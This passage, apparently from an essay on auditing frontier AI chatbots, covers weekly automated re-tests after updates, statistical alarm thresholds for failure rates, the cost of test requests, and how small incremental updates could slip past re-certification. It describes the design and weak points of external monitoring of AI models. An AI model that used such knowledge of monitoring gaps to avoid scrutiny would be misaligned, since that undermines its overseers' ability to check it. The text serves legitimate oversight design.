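No outside team could repeat all ten steps every week. The company can run a small automated version after each update, using fresh requests supplied by the outside team, and call that team back if the results get worse.

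The company also needs a separate rule for when to raise the alarm. Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is 0.1 per cent and the company sends 299 requests a week. If a single failure raised the alarm, false alarms would occur in about 26 per cent of weeks, and staff might soon ignore them. If the alarm required at least two failures in the same week, a false alarm would occur about once every 27 weeks. This rule would still catch a rise to 1 per cent in the first week 80 per cent of the time, and a rise to 3 per cent almost always.

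A year of these checks would use up 15,548 requests. People could write some of them and have an AI model produce variations, but the variations might be too similar to count as independent trials.

Weekly checks cannot show whether an update has changed something the test doesn't measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new certificate. No frontier model would stay certified for long if every small update cancelled its certificate, but if only major releases did, a company could change its chatbot a great deal in small steps without triggering a new audit. Comparing each version with the last one that outsiders tested, instead of with last week's, would partly address this by measuring the accumulated change, though someone would still have to decide how much change is acceptable.
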